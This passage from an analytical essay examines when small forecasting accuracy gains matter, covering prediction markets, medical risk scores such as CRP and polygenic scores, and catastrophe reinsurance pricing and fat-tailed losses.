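Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten objects that the market's gain was half as large as the gain from knowing how good the teams were. He also points out that leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games uncertain, so even a large advance in forecasting would look small. Goel and colleagues had partly anticipated this by looking only at games between a winning and a losing team. In those games, the markets' errors were 13.0 and 13.2 points, compared with 13.5 for the model. Such games are still far from certain, so this doesn't show how the methods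 would compare on easier questions.

Films are a better test of the objection, since nobody designs them to be unpredictable. For 97 films, Goel and colleagues compared the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a market that uses play money, with a model based on the number of screens and the number of web searches. They measured errors in the logarithm of opening-weekend takings:

| Method | Error on the log scale | Typical factor by which it was wrong |
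|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for every film | 1.90 | 6.7 |
| Screens and web searches | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Market | 0.65 | 1.9 |

A 6% improvement on a log scale, which Alexander thinks sounds "pretty good", reduces the typical error only from a factor of 2.0 to 1.9. The market's gain over the model was about a thirtieth of the model's gain over the constant forecast, so his claim that it was "half as large" holds for football but not for films. He is right that the model already had most of the useful information about each film, which is also why refining it further adds little accuracy.

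The more recent *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compared bets on US measles cases on Polymarket, a betting site, with a simple, standard statistical model that used only past case counts. The model had a better log score than the market in every month from January to April 2026. For flu, the market did worse than most of the research models that a US health agency collects. When the market's forecasts were combined with the average of those models, the best mixture gave the market no weight by either the Brier or the log score.

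These markets were small, with about $15,000 to $25,000 traded in an average week. In the first flu market, bettors gave a nearly 8% probability to cumulative totals lower than the one already reported. The comparison also averages each market's score over its whole life, including early prices that may have reflected less data than the model had. It is evidence that prices in a thinly traded market can leave out information that a simple model captures, but we can learn little from it about whether a refined model could do better.

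### Why the last refinement can be a bettor's whole edge

In a blog post on their study, Goel and colleagues liken ranking prediction methods to ranking the runners in the 2008 Olympic 100 metres final. The last finisher was 0.34 seconds, or about 3.5%, behind Usain Bolt, which is close to the football market's advantage over the model. They mean this as a warning against caring too much about rank, but rank matters to a bettor, who is paid for being more accurate than the price and earns nothing for the part of her forecast that the price already contains.

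In football, the root mean squared error for the chance of a home win was 0.46 for the market and 0.47 for the simple model. The market's Brier score was therefore better by roughly 0.01, though rounding makes this uncertain. A gambler who knew the market's probabilities and bet at odds set by the simple model would have about the same edge as the 60/40 forecaster, typically ten percentage points. Her wealth would grow by about 2% per bet before costs.

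In Las Vegas the same probabilities would earn her nothing, because the bookmakers already use them. When Goel and colleagues tried to improve the market's forecast by adding information about which teams were playing, the error stayed at 13.3 points.

In the two-predictor example, a refinement that barely improves the correlation with outcomes can still be valuable to an investor whose rivals use the simple model. Suppose the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the best forecast of a stock's return has a correlation of 0.1 with the outcome. Equal weights give 0.094, so the best weights add only about 6% to the correlation. But if other investors have already traded on the equal-weight forecast, the price reflects it, and someone who knows only that forecast has no edge. An investor with the best weights can still earn money from the part of her forecast that the price doesn't reflect. Explained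 variances subtract, so this remainder has a correlation of √(0.1² − 0.094²), or about 0.033, with the outcome. That is a third of the information coefficient she would have if nobody else had a model. With 900 independent forecasts a year, it would give her an information ratio of about 1.

Hand's warning about changing populations therefore matters more to bettors than to lenders. If a lender's refined model stops predicting better than the simple one, the lender still has a good model. A bettor who trades only on the difference between the two models has lost her edge and still has to pay trading costs.

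## Do small improvements in medical risk scores help patients?

Doctors use risk scores much as lenders do. For example, they estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years and prescribe a drug if it is high enough. Existing scores already include the most informative facts, such as age, blood pressure and smoking, so researchers who add a blood test or genetic data usually report a very small gain in accuracy.

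### Why does a strong risk factor barely improve a score?

Researchers usually start by measuring discrimination, which is how well a risk score ranks people who will have the event above those who will not. They express it as the C-statistic, or C-index. For heart attacks, the C-statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen person who will have one has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who won't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Khan, Greenland and colleagues (2026), in *Criteria to Assess the Predictive and Clinical Utility of Novel Models*, an American Heart Association statement, describe values of 0.70 or higher as acceptable or good. They warn that the same score will have a much lower C-statistic among people of similar age than in a group with a wide range of ages.

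Suppose risk scores are normally distributed, with the same standard deviation, among people who later have a heart attack and among those who don't. The C-statistic then depends only on how many standard deviations separate the two groups' averages. A C-statistic of 0.75 corresponds to a separation of 0.954. A new risk factor that multiplies the odds of a heart attack by 1.5 per standard deviation separates the groups by ln 1.5, or 0.405. If it is independent of the old score within each group, the combined separation is √(0.954² + 0.405²) = 1.036, which raises the C-statistic only to 0.768.

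| Odds multiplied, per standard deviation, by | C-statistic of the new factor alone | Added to a score with 0.75 | Added to a score with 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.551 | 0.754 | 0.852 |
| 1.5 | 0.613 | 0.768 | 0.859 |
| 3 | 0.781 | 0.848 | 0.902 |

The better a risk score already is, the less a new risk factor improves it. Most new factors also overlap with those already in the score, which usually reduces the gain further.

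The C-statistic also doesn't measure calibration. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of two scores for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy. The score with the higher C-statistic (0.67 versus 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated, so a doctor couldn't tell from these facts which score would lead to better decisions.

### Net benefit

A better ranking helps patients only if it changes their treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applies the logic of the cost-loss problem to medicine. If treatment helps a person with the disease by B and harms a person without it by H, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds H/(H + B). A 10% threshold therefore means the benefit is nine times the harm. The paper also derives two thresholds for a doctor who can order a test first. She should withhold treatment below the lower threshold,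 test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin used the treatment threshold to compare risk scores, in a method called decision curve analysis. It calculates each score's net benefit, which is true positives minus false positives weighted by the odds at the decision threshold, per person assessed:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

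Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients will have a heart attack and the threshold is 10%. Each false positive then counts a ninth as much as a true positive.

| Policy | True positives | False positives | Net true positives per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 80 | 920 | −22.2 |
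| Use score A | 60 | 250 | 32.2 |
| Use score B | 62 | 245 | 34.8 |

B yields about 2.6 more net true positives per 1,000 patients than A does. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* explains that the maximum net benefit equals the frequency of the event, so a perfect score would yield 80 per 1,000 in total.

The same advantage can look larger in other units. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) distinguishes the net benefit for the treated from the net benefit for the untreated, which counts correct decisions not to treat. By the second measure, B is ahead by 23 per 1,000, because at this threshold one true positive is worth nine avoided false positives.

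A decision curve plots net benefit against a range of thresholds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference". A patient who fears a heart attack much more than side effects has a low threshold, and one who dislikes taking pills has a high one. Vickers and colleagues recommend a score if it has the highest benefit across the range of thresholds that reasonable people might have.

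B's lead of 2.6 leaves out the cost and harm of any extra test that B needs. It also counts patients who would have a heart attack rather than the attacks that treatment prevents, which are what matter to patients. If the drug prevents one attack in five, treating two more of these patients per 1,000 prevents 0.4 attacks, so a doctor would have to use B on 2,500 people to prevent one more attack. Using B would also mean that three fewer people per 1,000 take the drug.

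Pauker and Kassirer's model fits a patient who either already has a disease or doesn't, so it needs care when treatment is meant to prevent the predicted outcome, such as a future heart attack. *The threshold model revisited* shows that applying the model's original formula in such cases can count the outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the benefit.

B's lead could also be luck. If B correctly moved eight patients who later had heart attacks above the threshold and wrongly moved six below it, its net gain would be two patients, with a standard error of almost four.

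### C-reactive protein and fibrinogen

C-reactive protein (CRP) and fibrinogen, a clotting protein, both rise in the blood with inflammation. *C-Reactive Protein, Fibrinogen, and Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* (Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration, 2012) pooled 52 studies of 246,669 people with no history of cardiovascular disease to test whether either protein improves predictions of a first heart attack or stroke.

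Adding CRP to the standard risk factors raised the C-index by 0.0039, and adding fibrinogen raised it by 0.0027. Risk was 1.20 times as high for each standard deviation increase in CRP, for which the table's method gives a rise of about 0.004 from a starting C-index of 0.75. HDL cholesterol, which doctors routinely measure, had added only 0.0050.

The Collaboration then estimated what these gains would mean for 100,000 adults aged 40 or over. About 15,000 would have a ten-year risk between 10% and 20%, and 13,199 of them would not qualify for a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) under the US guidelines of the time. Measuring CRP in those 13,199 would raise the estimated risk of 690 people above 20%, and 151 of the 690 would have a heart attack or stroke. If statins prevent a fifth of these events, testing CRP and treating the 690 would prevent about 30 over ten years, or one for every 440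 people tested. Testing fibrinogen instead would prevent one for every 490.

These estimates assume that everyone who qualifies takes the drug. CRP improved discrimination in men (by 0.0077) but hardly at all in women (0.0007). The Collaboration treats this difference with caution because it had looked at many subgroups and had no good explanation for it.

The figure of 440 doesn't include any harm from treating another 690 people, whose average risk is 21.9%, just above the 20% threshold. If a statin's benefits and harms really balanced at a risk of 20%, the gain would be only 151 − 539/4, or about 16 net true positives per 100,000 adults.

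If statins are worthwhile at lower risks, treating the 690 people does more good, but doctors also have less need for the test. Treating all 13,199 people without measuring CRP would prevent about 350 events, more than ten times as many as treating only the 690, so changing the threshold could matter far more than refining the score. Guidelines later moved toward treating people at lower risk. Khan and colleagues report that trial evidence supported a statin threshold of 5% to 7.5% on a newer American score.

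### Polygenic scores

A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of hundreds to millions of common DNA variants on a person's risk of a disease. *Polygenic risk scores for cardiovascular disease*, a 2026 review, finds that adding one to a clinical score typically raises the C-index by 0.01 to 0.03, several times as much as adding CRP does. According to the review, the evidence shows a strong statistical association but does not establish that patients benefit.

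Genomics, a firm that sells polygenic scores, reported a larger-sounding gain in November 2025 from adding one to PREVENT, the current American Heart Association risk equations. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *AHA 2025 new study Genomics shows polygenic risk scores improve accuracy*, the net reclassification improvement was 6% in data from the Kaiser Permanente Research Bank, but this measure can exaggerate a score's usefulness.

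*Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores* (Hingorani, 2025) argues that these scores have no value in preventing disease. If doctors set the cut-off so that 5% of unaffected people test positive, the typical score catches only 11% of those who will get the disease, whereas a good screening test would catch 80%. At the same cut-off, a 2023 score for coronary artery disease caught only 14%, compared with 11% for its 2018 predecessor, despite drawing on data from more than 1.4 million people.

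Pauker and Kassirer's testing thresholds show how this weakness limits a test's effect on one patient's treatment. Suppose treatment is worthwhile above a 10% risk, and the test is free and harmless. The 11% test can change the decision only if the patient's risk was between about 5% and 11% beforehand, while the 80% test can change it anywhere between about 0.7% and 35%. A polygenic score combined with other risk factors gives a finer estimate than a positive or negative result, but it still changes most patients' estimated risk only slightly.

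Hingorani also recalculated what happens when doctors add a polygenic score to conventional risk factors and prescribe statins at a 10% risk:

| Data | Detection rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after | People genotyped per extra event prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2021 | 60%, 61% | 24%, 23% | 5,882 |
| Genomics, using UK Biobank | 81%, 84% | 42%, 41% | 8,879 |

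The last column leaves out the people who no longer receive unnecessary treatment. In the first row, there are about 80 more true positives per 100,000 people and about 920 fewer false positives. At a 10% threshold, that is a gain of 1.8 net true positives per 1,000, which is not far below B's advantage over A. More than half of the gain comes from avoided treatment. The second row gives a gain of about 1.7. Both figures are rough because the published rates are rounded to whole percentages.

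Comparing 5,882 with the 440 for CRP is also biased against genetic testing, because Hingorani assumes that everyone has the genetic test, while the Collaboration tested only people at intermediate risk. If it had measured CRP in all 100,000 adults and prevented the same 30 events, the number tested per event would have been 3,333.

In a pilot study of 836 people in Britain, a polygenic score moved 5% above the threshold for statin eligibility and 5% below it, and left eligibility unchanged for the other 90%. Hingorani stresses that the number eligible stayed the same. The change could still prevent heart attacks if the people who gain eligibility have a higher risk than those who lose it, but the study is too small to establish whether they do.

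His evidence on consistency is harder to answer. Researchers applied 46 polygenic scores for coronary disease to 170,000 people. The scores were about equally accurate across the group, yet the same person could rank at the 5th percentile on one and the 95th on another. As with flat maxima, equally accurate models can disagree about individuals, and here the choice of score could determine whether someone gets treatment.

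A simpler rule may prevent as many deaths as a risk score. In a British model of breast screening, genotyping all women in their forties (more than four million) and offering mammograms to the 20% with the highest polygenic scores would prevent an estimated 102 deaths. Lowering the screening age for everyone from 50 to 48 would prevent a similar number without any genotyping.

### Have better scores improved patients' health in trials?

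The largest relevant trial, WISDOM, randomly assigned 28,372 American women aged 40 to 74 to annual mammograms or to screening based on their risk of breast cancer. The risk estimate combined clinical factors, breast density, a polygenic score and tests for mutations in nine genes. Women at the highest risk alternated mammograms with MRI scans, and women at low risk had fewer mammograms.

After about five years, the rate of cancers at stage IIB or later was 30 per 100,000 woman-years with risk-based screening and 48 with annual screening. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 40 fewer to 4 more, so risk-based screening met the trial's preset standard for being no worse, but the trial did not show that it was better. These rates imply only around 55 such cancers in total. Women in the risk-based group had fewer mammograms, but the trial did not find the reduction in biopsies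 its organisers had hoped for.

WISDOM tested the polygenic score as part of a package, so its results don't show how much the score contributed. LabMedica's *Genetic Testing Improves Comprehensive Risk-Based Screening for Breast Cancer* reports that the genetic results together moved up to 14% of participants to a different screening category. Rare mutations with large effects may account for much of any benefit.

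The evidence for heart disease is thinner. In the MI-GENES trial, which *Polygenic Risk Scores in Cardiovascular Prevention* reviews, some patients learned their genetic risk of heart disease. They had lower LDL cholesterol and were more likely to take statins than patients who received only a conventional estimate. Later follow-up suggested that they also had fewer cardiovascular events. The gain may have come partly from motivating patients, an effect that the C-statistic doesn't measure.

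*Pragmatic trial assessing polygenic risk driven statin therapy for cardiovascular disease prevention* describes a larger trial in Estonia that has yet to report results. It will assign 2,700 people with high polygenic scores to a statin or usual care and count cardiovascular events and deaths over five years. Statins reduce risk by a similar proportion in most groups, so the trial could succeed without showing that choosing patients by genetics works better than choosing them by age.

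The Irish STOP-HF trial has already evaluated a blood test in this way. Doctors measured BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, and gave patients with high levels more intensive preventive care. According to Khan and colleagues, this reduced new cases of heart failure and of weakness in the heart's main pumping chamber. Like WISDOM, the trial tested the prediction and the extra care together.

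### How reclassification indices can mislead

In 2008 Michael Pencina and colleagues introduced the net reclassification improvement, or NRI, partly because the C-statistic changes so little when a strong new risk factor is added. Researchers divide patients into risk categories. For patients who have the event, they take the share the new score moves to a higher category and subtract the share it moves to a lower one. For patients who don't, they do the reverse. The NRI is the sum of the two results.

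With a single 10% threshold, score B has an NRI over score A of 2/80 + 5/920, or 3.0%, but the net share of patients it classifies better is 0.7%, or seven in 1,000.

The NRI can be positive for a score that makes decisions worse. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 people will have a heart attack, the threshold is 20%, and a new score produces two more true positives per 1,000 people but also ten more false positives. Its NRI is 2/80 − 10/920, or +1.4%. At that threshold, a false positive does a quarter as much harm as a true positive does good, so the net benefit falls by the equivalent of half a true positive per 1,000 people. The NRI is still positive because it gives each true positive 11.5 times the weight of a false positive, which is the ratio of people who don't have a heart attack to people who do.

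With three risk categories, the NRI also counts moves that don't change treatment. CRP moved 1,522 people from intermediate to low risk. These moves count toward the NRI of 1.52% because most of those people never had an event, but none of them would have received a statin in either category.

A version called the continuous NRI drops the categories and counts any change in predicted risk, so a move from 3.0% to 3.1% counts as much as one from 8% to 25%. Under the assumptions used for the C-statistic table, a factor as weak as CRP has a continuous NRI of about 14%, however good the old score is. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* notes that both versions have been criticized. *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement* notes that even an NRI below 1% can appear statistically significant, and that some statisticians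 doubt the significance tests are valid.

Khan and colleagues, who include Pencina, now advise against using the continuous NRI to judge clinical usefulness. They recommend reporting calibration, the change in the C-statistic with its confidence interval, and the NRI at an accepted treatment threshold, separately for people with and without events. Where no threshold exists, they suggest using the frequency of the event, because the NRI's weights then match those of net benefit. They also recommend decision curves and testing on new populations. In one review, more than half of the 1,382 cardiovascular prediction models had never been tested on a new population.

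*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* criticizes net benefit too, arguing that in most applications nobody knows how the loss from a false positive compares with the gain from a true one. Plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds partly answers this, but someone still has to decide which range is reasonable, and two scores' curves may cross within it. The objection applies at least as strongly to the NRI, which also weighs true against false positives but doesn't let the user choose the weights.

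### When is a small gain worth having?

A small gain is most useful when many patients are close to the treatment threshold and doctors can limit the test to them. If a CRP test costs $20, testing only the intermediate group would cost about $8,800 per event prevented, and testing everyone would cost about $67,000, excluding the cost of the drugs. Under the Collaboration's assumptions, targeted testing would prevent about 9,000 heart attacks and strokes over ten years in a country with 30 million adults over 40.

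The price of the test matters as much as the size of the gain. If a hospital can improve a score using data already in its records, even one extra net true positive per 1,000 may justify the change. A polygenic test costs more, but a person needs it only once, and the same DNA sample can provide scores for many diseases. Hingorani weighs the cost against the benefit for one disease at a time, which may understate the combined value of the scores, though the follow-up needed for false positives would also add up across diseases.

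Better predictions matter more when a treatment is expensive or scarce. A scan for calcium in the coronary arteries is one of the few additions that improve cardiovascular scores substantially, raising the C-statistic by about 0.09 in one comparison. Khan and colleagues cite a model of GLP-1 drugs, costly medicines for diabetes and obesity, in which doctors would need to treat 79 people with high calcium scores to prevent one cardiovascular event, compared with 237 people with no calcium. A health service with enough of the drug for 1,000 patients could prevent about 13 events in the first group and four in the second. With a cheap and fairly safe drug such as a statin, the service can lower the threshold for treatment and treat nearly everyone whose risk is in doubt, so a better score would change few decisions.

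## What is accuracy worth when the event is rare and the loss is large?

Doctors usually act on risks of 5% or more, but companies that insure against hurricanes and earthquakes have to price events with a yearly chance of 1% or 2%. Suppose a reinsurer, which sells insurance to other insurers, agrees to pay up to $100 million of an insurer's hurricane losses above some high threshold. For simplicity, assume that a storm costs the reinsurer either nothing or the full $100 million. The reinsurer puts the chance of paying at 1% a year, but the correct figure is 2%.

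This error barely changes the reinsurer's expected Brier score, which is 0.0197 instead of 0.0196. But its expected loss is $2 million a year, not the $1 million it estimated. If it charges a premium of $1.5 million, it expects to make $500,000 a year but on average loses $500,000.

A Brier gain of 0.0001 is worth an average of 0.005% of the possible loss, or $5,000 here, to users whose decision thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The correct forecast is worth a hundred times that to this reinsurer, because the reinsurer would turn down the contract. Only users with thresholds between 1% and 2% would change their decision, and competition tends to push reinsurers into that range by driving premiums towards expected losses.

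The error worsens the log score by 0.0039, or 4%, but the Brier score by only 0.5%. The two scores differ most for a forecaster who says 0%. Her expected Brier score is only 0.0004 worse than the best possible, but her log score becomes infinitely bad the first time the event happens. Neither score depends on how much money is at stake.

By the earlier conversion from Brier gain to growth, the same small gain is worth about 25 times as much at a 1% price as at a 50% price, though for a one-percentage-point edge the exact ratio is about 20. But rare events give a bettor few chances to profit. If she could buy a contract worth two cents for one cent once a year, her wealth would grow by 0.39% per bet and take 177 years to double.

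### How long does it take to check a small probability?

Astronomers settled the risk from asteroid 2024 YR4 by observing it for longer, but a hurricane layer gives only one yes/no result a year. Suppose a reinsurer initially thinks the annual chance of a storm hitting the layer is equally likely to be 1% or 2%. A hit doubles the odds in favour of 2%. A year without a hit lowers them by only about 1%, so it takes about 68 such years to cancel one hit.

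If 2% is correct, the logarithm of the odds favouring 2% over 1% rises by an average of 0.0039 a year, which is again the gap in log score. At that average rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes ln 20 / 0.0039, or about 765 independent years. A century without a hit has a 37% chance of happening if the yearly risk is 1% and a 13% chance if it is 2%, so it would favour 1% by less than three to one.

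Nobody has 765 years of comparable records, and even recent ones go out of date. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) includes figures from Verisk, which collects loss data and sells catastrophe models. Insured losses from severe thunderstorms in the United States rose from about $4 billion a year in 1998–2005 to over $40 billion in 2021–2025. Verisk attributes the increase to more insured property in exposed places and more expensive claims.

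Insurers can learn faster by pooling data from many regions. If 100 regions were independent and each had the same 2% risk, they would provide 765 years of data in less than eight years. But one storm can hit several regions, and a warm ocean can raise the risk in many at once. If every pair of regions had a correlation of 0.05, the formula for correlated bets implies that the 100 regions would count as about 17 independent ones, and the test would take around 45 years. The test would also check only the average risk, so a model could pass even if it wrongly gave half the regions a 1% risk and the other half 3%.

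### Catastrophe models

Insurers make up for the missing history with simulations. A catastrophe model generates thousands of years of possible storms or earthquakes, estimates the wind or shaking at each insured building and the damage it would cause, then applies the insurance terms. If storms hit the layer in 200 of 10,000 simulated years, the modelled risk is 2% a year. With that many simulated years, the standard error from sampling is only 0.14 percentage points, but simulating more years cannot correct a wrong assumption about how often strong storms form.

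Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* estimates that insured property losses from natural catastrophes average $171 billion a year worldwide. It adds that major events of 2025, such as the Los Angeles fires, fell within the modelled range. This is weak evidence that the models are accurate about 1% risks, because a wide range will include most years' events even if the models are wrong about the rarest ones.

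*Reinsurers face 10%+ cuts on Jan. 1* (Green, 2026) reports that reinsurers also test their main model and that alternatives are getting easier to use. Comparing models can show that they disagree, but not which one is right. Because vendors sell their models, outsiders can rarely compare estimates for the same layer.

Disagreement among reinsurers is costly even if none of them is biased. Suppose five reinsurers estimate the 2% risk independently, each typically off by a factor of about 1.35, and the one with the lowest estimate offers the lowest price and wins the contract. The winning estimate is then typically about 1.4%, so the winner has to charge roughly 40% more than the loss it expects to break even. If all five use the same model, their estimates differ less and this problem shrinks, but they all share the model's errors.

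### How do investors price catastrophe bonds?

A catastrophe bond passes the same kind of risk to investors. They put up, say, $100 million, which a separate company holds in safe assets. The insurer pays them a yearly spread on top of the interest from those assets. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer takes some or all of the money. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends.

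Investors compare catastrophe bonds by their multiple, the spread divided by the modelled expected loss. Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market expected total return just 6% for 2026* (2026) gives an example from the consultancy Lane Financial, in which an expected loss of 2.56% and a multiple of 2.13 give a spread of 5.45%. That leaves 2.89% after expected losses, and adding interest of about 3.1% gives an expected total return of 6%. Reinsurance premiums also have to cover the expected loss and a margin.

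The margin pays investors for tying up their capital and risking a very large loss, and it protects them from model errors. In the table, an investor takes on $100 million of risk at the average multiples Artemis reports for new bonds, and believes the chance of losing it all is 1% a year.

| Multiple | Yearly spread | Average profit if the risk is 1% | Average profit if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
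| 4.82 (second quarter of 2023) | $4.82 million | $3.82 million | $2.82 million |
| 3.14 (second quarter of 2025) | $3.14 million | $2.14 million | $1.14 million |
| 2.29 (second quarter of 2026) | $2.29 million | $1.29 million | $0.29 million |
| 1.5 (the reinsurer above) | $1.50 million | $0.50 million | −$0.50 million |

In 2023 an investor could have underestimated the risk by a factor of nearly five before losing money on average. By 2026 that factor had fallen to 2.29. The average spread on new bonds fell from 7.23% to 6.63% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, although their modelled expected loss rose from about 2.3% to 2.9%.

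The fund manager Plenum put the average spread across all outstanding bonds at 5.72% in late May 2026, down from 6.59% a year earlier (Artemis, 2026). Spreads usually fall late in the hurricane season and rise again before the next one. *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017* (Evans, 2026) reports that they reached that low in October 2026. *Global and US property cat rates down 16%* (Willard, 2026) puts the fall in property catastrophe reinsurance prices at 16% over the year to the July renewals.

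Plenum's executives suggested that spreads might fall by another 10% in 2027 (Willard, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads may decrease 10% in 2027*). That would lower a multiple of 2.29 to about 2.1. At that multiple, an investor whose model underestimated the risk by half would barely break even. Accurate forecasts are therefore worth more to investors when the cover they provide is cheaper.

### Have better hazard forecasts earned money?

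A catastrophe bond index from the reinsurer Swiss Re returned 7.7% a year from February 2002 to March 2026, according to Moneycab's *Markt für Katastrophenanleihen steuert laut Studie auf erneutes Rekordjahr zu* (2026). Investors could earn that return by bearing the risk, without forecasting it better than anyone else.

Actual losses have averaged 0.84% a year, less than the models implied, according to a fund manager's figures reported by Artemis. The models may overstate the risk, or investors may have been lucky. About three quarters of the market's exposure is to US hurricanes, so many bonds could lose money in the same year. Suppose the market loses 24% in one year out of ten, on average, and nothing in the others. Its expected loss is 2.4% a year, but it has a 27% chance of at most one bad year in 25, and its average loss over that period would then be below 1% a year.

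Lane Financial provides a rare example of a forecast that improved during a season. It first estimated that the bonds would return 8.5% in 2025, then raised this to 10.5% in October, when market prices suggested that hurricane losses would be low. Funds went on to earn roughly 9% to 14%. This doesn't show that anyone made money by forecasting hazards better than the market, because the revision relied on market prices and the example covers a single quiet season that was mostly over by October.

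### Losses with no typical size

A reinsurer can lose at most $100 million on the layer. Taleb (2019) argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that skill at yes/no questions doesn't carry over to losses that have no such limit and no typical size.

Suppose an insurer without reinsurance has a 2% chance of a hurricane loss above $100 million. Multiplying the two gives an expected cost of $2 million, but this ignores how far the loss might exceed $100 million. If losses followed a normal distribution, the omission would be minor, because the average loss beyond a threshold with a 1% chance of being exceeded is only about 14% larger than the threshold, with both measured from the mean.

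Many disasters have fatter tails. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of a loss greater than x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is the tail index. If α is above 1, the average loss beyond any threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold. With an α of 2, the average loss above $100 million is $200 million, so the expected cost of such storms is $4 million a year. With an α of 1.16, which matches the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, the average is $725 million and the expected cost is $14.5 million. Two forecasters who both give a 2% chance get the same Brier and log scores, even if one is right about the tail and the other is badly wrong.

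A large loss can become less likely while its expected cost rises. Taleb's example uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss is normally distributed. If the average loss stays at $10 million but the standard deviation of its logarithm rises from 1 to 2, the chance of a loss above $10 million falls from 31% to 16%, while the amount such losses contribute to the average rises from $6.9 million to $8.4 million.

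Taleb also describes how the bank Morgan Stanley tried to protect itself against a housing collapse in 2007. It took positions that would gain from a mild fall in prices and lose heavily from a large one. It correctly predicted a fall, but the fall was larger than it had bet on.

This argument matters most to an insurer that issues a catastrophe bond, because the insurer still bears any loss above the layer the bond covers, and least to the bond's investors, who can't lose more than they put in.

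Tails are also hard to estimate from past losses. Pasquale Cirillo, in his section of *Forecasting* (2020), gives a cautious rule of thumb that losses with an α of 2.5 or less are practically unpredictable, because their average takes too many observations to stabilize. Cirillo has often written with Taleb, so their views are not independent.

### The superforecasters' reply

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) extended the argument to pandemics and attacked the research on superforecasters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that forecasting tournaments were never meant to estimate the tails of distributions. The US intelligence agency that sponsored the tournaments wanted better answers to questions that could be settled soon, and its question writers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of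 happening.

Tetlock and his co-authors think the two approaches complement each other. Forecasters try to separate real threats from false alarms, and policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept. In an illustration based roughly on tournament results, when both groups catch half of the real threats, ordinary forecasters raise false alarms in 31% of the cases where there is no real threat, and superforecasters in 16%. Tetlock and his co-authors also argue that nobody can avoid judging probabilities. Society can't afford to prepare fully for every imaginable catastrophe, so anyone who wants precautions against some must have judged the others too unlikely.

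They concede that training and selecting forecasters probably helps less as events get rarer, and say nobody knows how rare events must be before the benefit disappears. For disasters that might kill millions, they suggest asking forecasters for full probability distributions and scoring them with rules such as the log score, which heavily penalises forecasters who misjudge tiny probabilities.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, question whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a difference in any practical situation. It would for someone whose decision threshold was 16%, as in the dam example. Their stronger point is that "conflict" can mean anything from a skirmish to a world war, and the probability alone doesn't indicate which.

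Forecasters can partly solve this by answering a series of yes/no questions about larger and larger losses, but if the tail is fat enough, much of the expected cost still comes from losses above the highest threshold. If α is 1.16 and the highest threshold is 1,000 times the lowest, only one in 3,000 of the losses that pass the lowest threshold also passes the highest, but those few account for a third of the expected cost. If α is 2, they account for only 0.1%. Yes/no forecasts can therefore be a good guide to moderately fat-tailed losses, but for the fattest tails, estimates of the expected cost depend mainly on assumptions that no tournament can test.

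Taleb and his co-authors put the tail index for both pandemics and wars below 1, which would make the expected loss infinite if deaths had no upper limit. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the expected loss is finite, but it depends almost entirely on the worst cases.

### What if the risk model is wrong?

Even a carefully calculated probability is correct only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as

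P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance if so. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model built from it and in the calculations. Calculation errors alone are common. Studies of hospital drug charts found wrong doses in about 1% to 2% of cases, and NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used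 imperial units and another used metric.

The correction matters only when the stated risk is very low. One bond class in Artemis's report had an expected loss of only 0.13% a year. If there is a 2% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true expected loss is 5%, the overall expected loss is 0.23%, about 1.75 times the modelled figure. The same correction would raise an expected loss of 2.5% only to 2.55%. This may be one reason some bonds with expected losses below 1% had multiples above 10 in 2026.

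For the very smallest probabilities, the calculated number hardly matters. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might create a black hole that destroys the Earth. One physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper argues that courts should also ask how likely such an estimate is to be wrong.

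In the one-in-a-billion example, proving that the argument, if sound, rules out the catastrophe entirely would lower the overall risk by only 0.1%. A second, independent and equally reliable argument for the same one-in-a-billion estimate would lower the risk from about one in a million to about two in a billion, because both arguments would have to be flawed. But two models built on the same theory and data can share a flaw, so adding the second would lower the risk by much less.

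## Have AI forecasters turned accuracy gains into money?

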